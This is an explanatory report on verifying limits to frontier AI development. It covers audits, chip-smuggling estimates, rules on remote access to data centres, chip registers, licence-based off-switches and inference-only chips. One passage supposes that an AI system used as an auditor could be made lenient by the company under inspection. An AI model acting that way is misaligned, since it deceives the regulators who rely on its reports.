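The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access that auditors can have, starting with public information. At the next level, a company answers a set of questions or runs tests for the auditor, as companies did for METR's Frontier Risk Report. Auditors with employee-level access can look through the company's systems, and embedded auditors also work alongside its staff. The most intrusive option is to check compute directly, for example with network taps, devices that monitor the data passing between machines.

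METR has had something similar to employee-level access at Anthropic, where it measured unreleased models. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators in permanently, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed Amodei's proposal for such access, according to *The Law of Stop*, but their endorsement doesn't oblige either company to let anyone in. A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it when an evaluator finds something embarrassing.

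An auditor with employee-level access can probably check most mandates by comparing a company's safety plan with what its engineers do. A compute floor or a research-model lag takes more work to check, because the auditor also has to check individual customers or read logs of how staff used each model.

Evaluators may not be independent of the companies they inspect. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. An outside evaluator could face similar pressure if the company can replace it with a more agreeable one.

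The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could certify auditors, as it does with the bodies that accredit colleges or classify ships. That would help keep out incompetent auditors, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Shipowners, for example, pay the societies that classify their ships. It would be better to charge every developer a fee and let the regulator choose and pay the auditors. A government agency could also do the audits itself, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

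Companies also worry about secrecy, because an evaluator with full access could take a valuable training method to a competitor. An AI system could do some of the auditing instead, report only whether the company has complied, and then have its memory wiped. But the best system for the job may come from a company under inspection, which would have a reason to make it lenient.

Another answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could use one to show that it had followed a rule without disclosing its code. Some chips also have a sealed area that can sign a statement about which program it ran. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would struggle to defeat such methods without physically tampering with their own data centres. But it considers them unnecessary for a domestic rule, because embedded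 auditors and government enforcement should be enough.

### What smuggling reveals about chip controls

Auditors inside a company can't see chips that it secretly uses elsewhere. The best evidence on how well governments can track chips comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that these controls cover sales but don't verify where the chips end up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives estimates of the chips that have reached China despite the controls.

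| What reached China or other restricted destinations | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips, through grey markets since October 2022 | Over 1 million | Analysts' estimate, in CSIS |
| Chips that TSMC made and Huawei obtained through front companies | More than 2 million | Allegation, in CSIS |
| Nvidia chips in the three months to July 2025 | About $1 billion | Reported estimate, in *5G CATS* |
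| Servers sent through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork | More than $300 million | US indictment of October 2026, in *5G CATS* |

These amounts may overlap, so they can't be added together. The indictment in the last row concerns the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. It is also an accusation, and no court had decided the case when police arrested him.

A top AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, so $1 billion would buy around 25,000. A year of smuggling at that rate would bring in 100,000, about as many as OpenAI needed to train GPT-6 Astra. But smuggled chips may go to many different buyers, who would have to pool them for a training run of that size. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that all of China still has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If he is right, China has not caught up in compute despite heavy smuggling,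 though nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

In the smuggling cases that *5G CATS* describes, investigators pieced together the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later. That may be soon enough to punish the smugglers, but by then someone may already have used the chips to train a model.

Chinese companies also used advanced chips without importing them. After the United States tightened its rules in 2023, many rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. An American company could avoid a domestic compute limit in the same way.

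### Making data centres report their customers

The US Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance is a measure of computing power that combines the speed of chips with the precision of their operations. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

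At full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a company should reach the limit long before it has enough chips in one place for a frontier run. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres and covers access through an intermediary. The rule also requires a foreign data centre to get permission before it starts using its existing chips for a restricted customer.

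Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the law will then presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Either way, a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding questions, which makes violations much easier to prove.

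According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres that already serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to American chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences because of the risk of diversion. The rule exempts recipients with American headquarters from this requirement but requires monthly reports. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

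The rule is too new to evaluate, and its purpose is to deny compute to China, not to limit American developers. But a compute permit system would need many of the same mechanisms. A government could require data centres to report any customer whose total compute passed a threshold, and count that compute against the permits of the customer's parent company. Alder would then need permits for chips it rented abroad, and a foreign data centre that failed to report could lose its supply of American chips.

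This would work only while data centres depend on chips that the United States controls. Tencent and Alibaba executives told investors they expected Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next models on Huawei chips. Each restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to switch, and an analyst quoted in the article expects the change to become irreversible.

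Cloud reports also have limits that better paperwork won't fix. A provider knows who rented its chips and for how long, but may not know whether the customer was training a model or running one. A developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself. Reports could also expose private matters or commercial secrets, a risk that Sastry and colleagues listed in their 2024 paper, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*. A high reporting threshold would address most of the privacy problem, since few people or small firms rent hundreds of AI chips at once. It wouldn't protect large developers' secrets, so the regulator would need good security.

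### A register of every AI chip

A complete register would cover chips that developers own as well as those they rent. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes such a register in its recommended policy, Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by a decade, until 2040.

Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would need strong protection against cyberattack. A data centre that trained models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it was running the code it claimed. Eventually, either country could halt the chips at any time.

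*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one way to build such a halt into future chips. The chip generates a random number, and the authority that controls the chip signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits. An old licence won't work because the number has changed, so the authority can stop the chip by not issuing a new one. In one of the paper's calculations, each part of the chip needs a new licence twice a day. Anyone who stole the secret key could keep forbidden chips running, and a criminal or a hostile government that controlled the licensing system could shut down legitimate ones.

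According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, and the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the untracked 1.5% would be 300,000, three times as many as a run like Astra's needed. A nearly complete register could therefore miss enough chips for such a run, although their owners would still have to bring them together and power them without attracting attention.

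Outsiders are far from that level of accuracy today. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers, which it estimated made up only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Counts also get revised, as in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the number of Huawei's main AI chips at one site from 118,000 to 104,700. Inspectors with legal powers could do much better, because they could ask for sales and tax records and then count the chips. Fithian points out that businesses have a strong reason to declare expensive computers to the tax authorities, since they lose a large deduction if they don't.

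Critics have called Plan A's register Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, by registering and inspecting factories and pharmacies, and that AI chips involve fewer and larger companies. The register would not cover ordinary phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could secretly use that many.

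This is a good answer for most people today, but it may not last. If production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, the options under Plan A would include a cap-and-trade system for them or a redesign that stopped them from training AI. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who runs old server hardware at home objected to the redesign because he doesn't want a chip that controls what he may do with his hardware. After 2030, Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can't recall such a model or add safeguards to it after release, but the ban would take away a freedom that researchers and small companies now have.

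### Chips that can't train a new model

Inspectors can use a register to locate chips, but they still have to check what each one is doing. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposed changing the chips instead. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, describes the plan he co-wrote as a "hardwired" pause. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which can run only approved models. Someone who stole or smuggled an inference-only chip still couldn't use it to build a better model.

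An inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training requires but running a model doesn't. The strictest version has the design and weights of one approved model built into its circuits. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the paper's authors, says that such chips already exist but aren't very attractive because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause on new models would make the chips a better investment.

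The plan depends on the small number of companies that can help make advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors. A few governments could therefore control the production of new chips, although they would also have to monitor the factories closely.

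Existing chips are a harder problem. Krueger says the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. With 20 million chips in the world, that would leave up to 20,000 unaccounted for, compared with the 300,000 that Plan A might miss. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, so 20,000 chips could not complete a similar run in that time. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, they could do so after about 18 months of improvement. A pause would probably slow that improvement, and the authors concede that a pause could last perhaps a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

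Until inference-only chips replaced the old ones, inspectors would have to verify that the old chips were running models and not training them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes three methods, any one of which could make its author confident that such checks would slow training substantially. Inspectors could make the chips do measurable work that accounts for more than 95% of their computation. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a long training run could not accumulate progress. Or they could recompute a data centre's outputs, so that less than 0.01% of the output channel's capacity could carry hidden data. As far as the author knows, nobody has built a demonstration that meets any of these standards.

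The proposal would also stop less progress than its name suggests, because companies could still get more out of existing models by using more compute for inference, as they could under a training permit. Somala's *Ban the H20* describes inference compute as an increasingly important driver of AI progress. The pause would, however, prevent a model from training its successor on the new chips, which is the main danger and one that a research-model lag would only slow.

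The owners of approved models would face little competition from newcomers for ten years. The paper acknowledges that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. An outside body would also have to decide which models to approve, and a place on its first list would be extremely valuable to a company.

### One country's limit or several countries' limit

The US government could order American companies to obey a permit scheme or capability budget without other countries' agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require pacing almost immediately. But a domestic limit would probably gain only the year or so that the group expects China to need to catch up, whereas an international agreement might gain decades.

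The longer delay would require much stronger inspection, because a state can hide a data centre on a military base, tamper with monitoring equipment or order a chip factory to falsify its records. A company that wants to deceive its own government has no army or intelligence service and needs its engineers to keep quiet. The AI Futures Project therefore wants hardware-based verification for an international limit, and thinks that the United States and China might demand more access to each other's companies than they would need to their own. The two countries would also have to agree on the auditors.

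Countries have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. However, a forbidden training run is harder to recognise than a missile, and frontier AI earns money, which those missiles did not.

An international compute limit would be easier to verify than an international capability budget. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the FLOP used in training and verify the limit by tracking chips and their use. Few governments would agree to let foreign testers examine their best unreleased models, including the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, as a capability budget would require.

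Letting companies trade permits across borders would give them another reason to hide compute. Suppose two countries have six permits each. Companies in the second country use six units of compute, but its inspectors find only three, so the companies sell the three permits they appear not to need. Companies in the first country can then use nine units, bringing the world total to 15 instead of 12. Without international trade, companies would gain from hiding compute only if they wanted to use more than six units themselves. Countries should therefore recognise each other's permits only if they trust each other's inspections.

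*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* found strong benefits from international rules on compute providers, model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits from rules on chip distribution. Countries could start with the first three, which would help them enforce their own limits even if they never agreed on a common limit. IFP similarly recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification technology.

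An agreement may not come soon. Chinese AI researchers have opposed calls for a slowdown and prefer targeted safeguards, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). The study of the hardwired pause covers only the case in which both countries want to stop and need proof that the other has done so. Fithian thinks it would be much harder to impose a pause on a superpower that refused, although other countries could slow it down by withholding equipment.

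The AI Futures Project warns that if both governments suddenly wanted to pause AI development and had not already built verification tools, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips because it could not prove what they were doing. Even a well-verified pause would become more dangerous to end as unused compute built up, because both countries could then develop AI much faster than before. Plan A proposes an arrangement for "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither country could benefit from its stockpile if the agreement collapsed.
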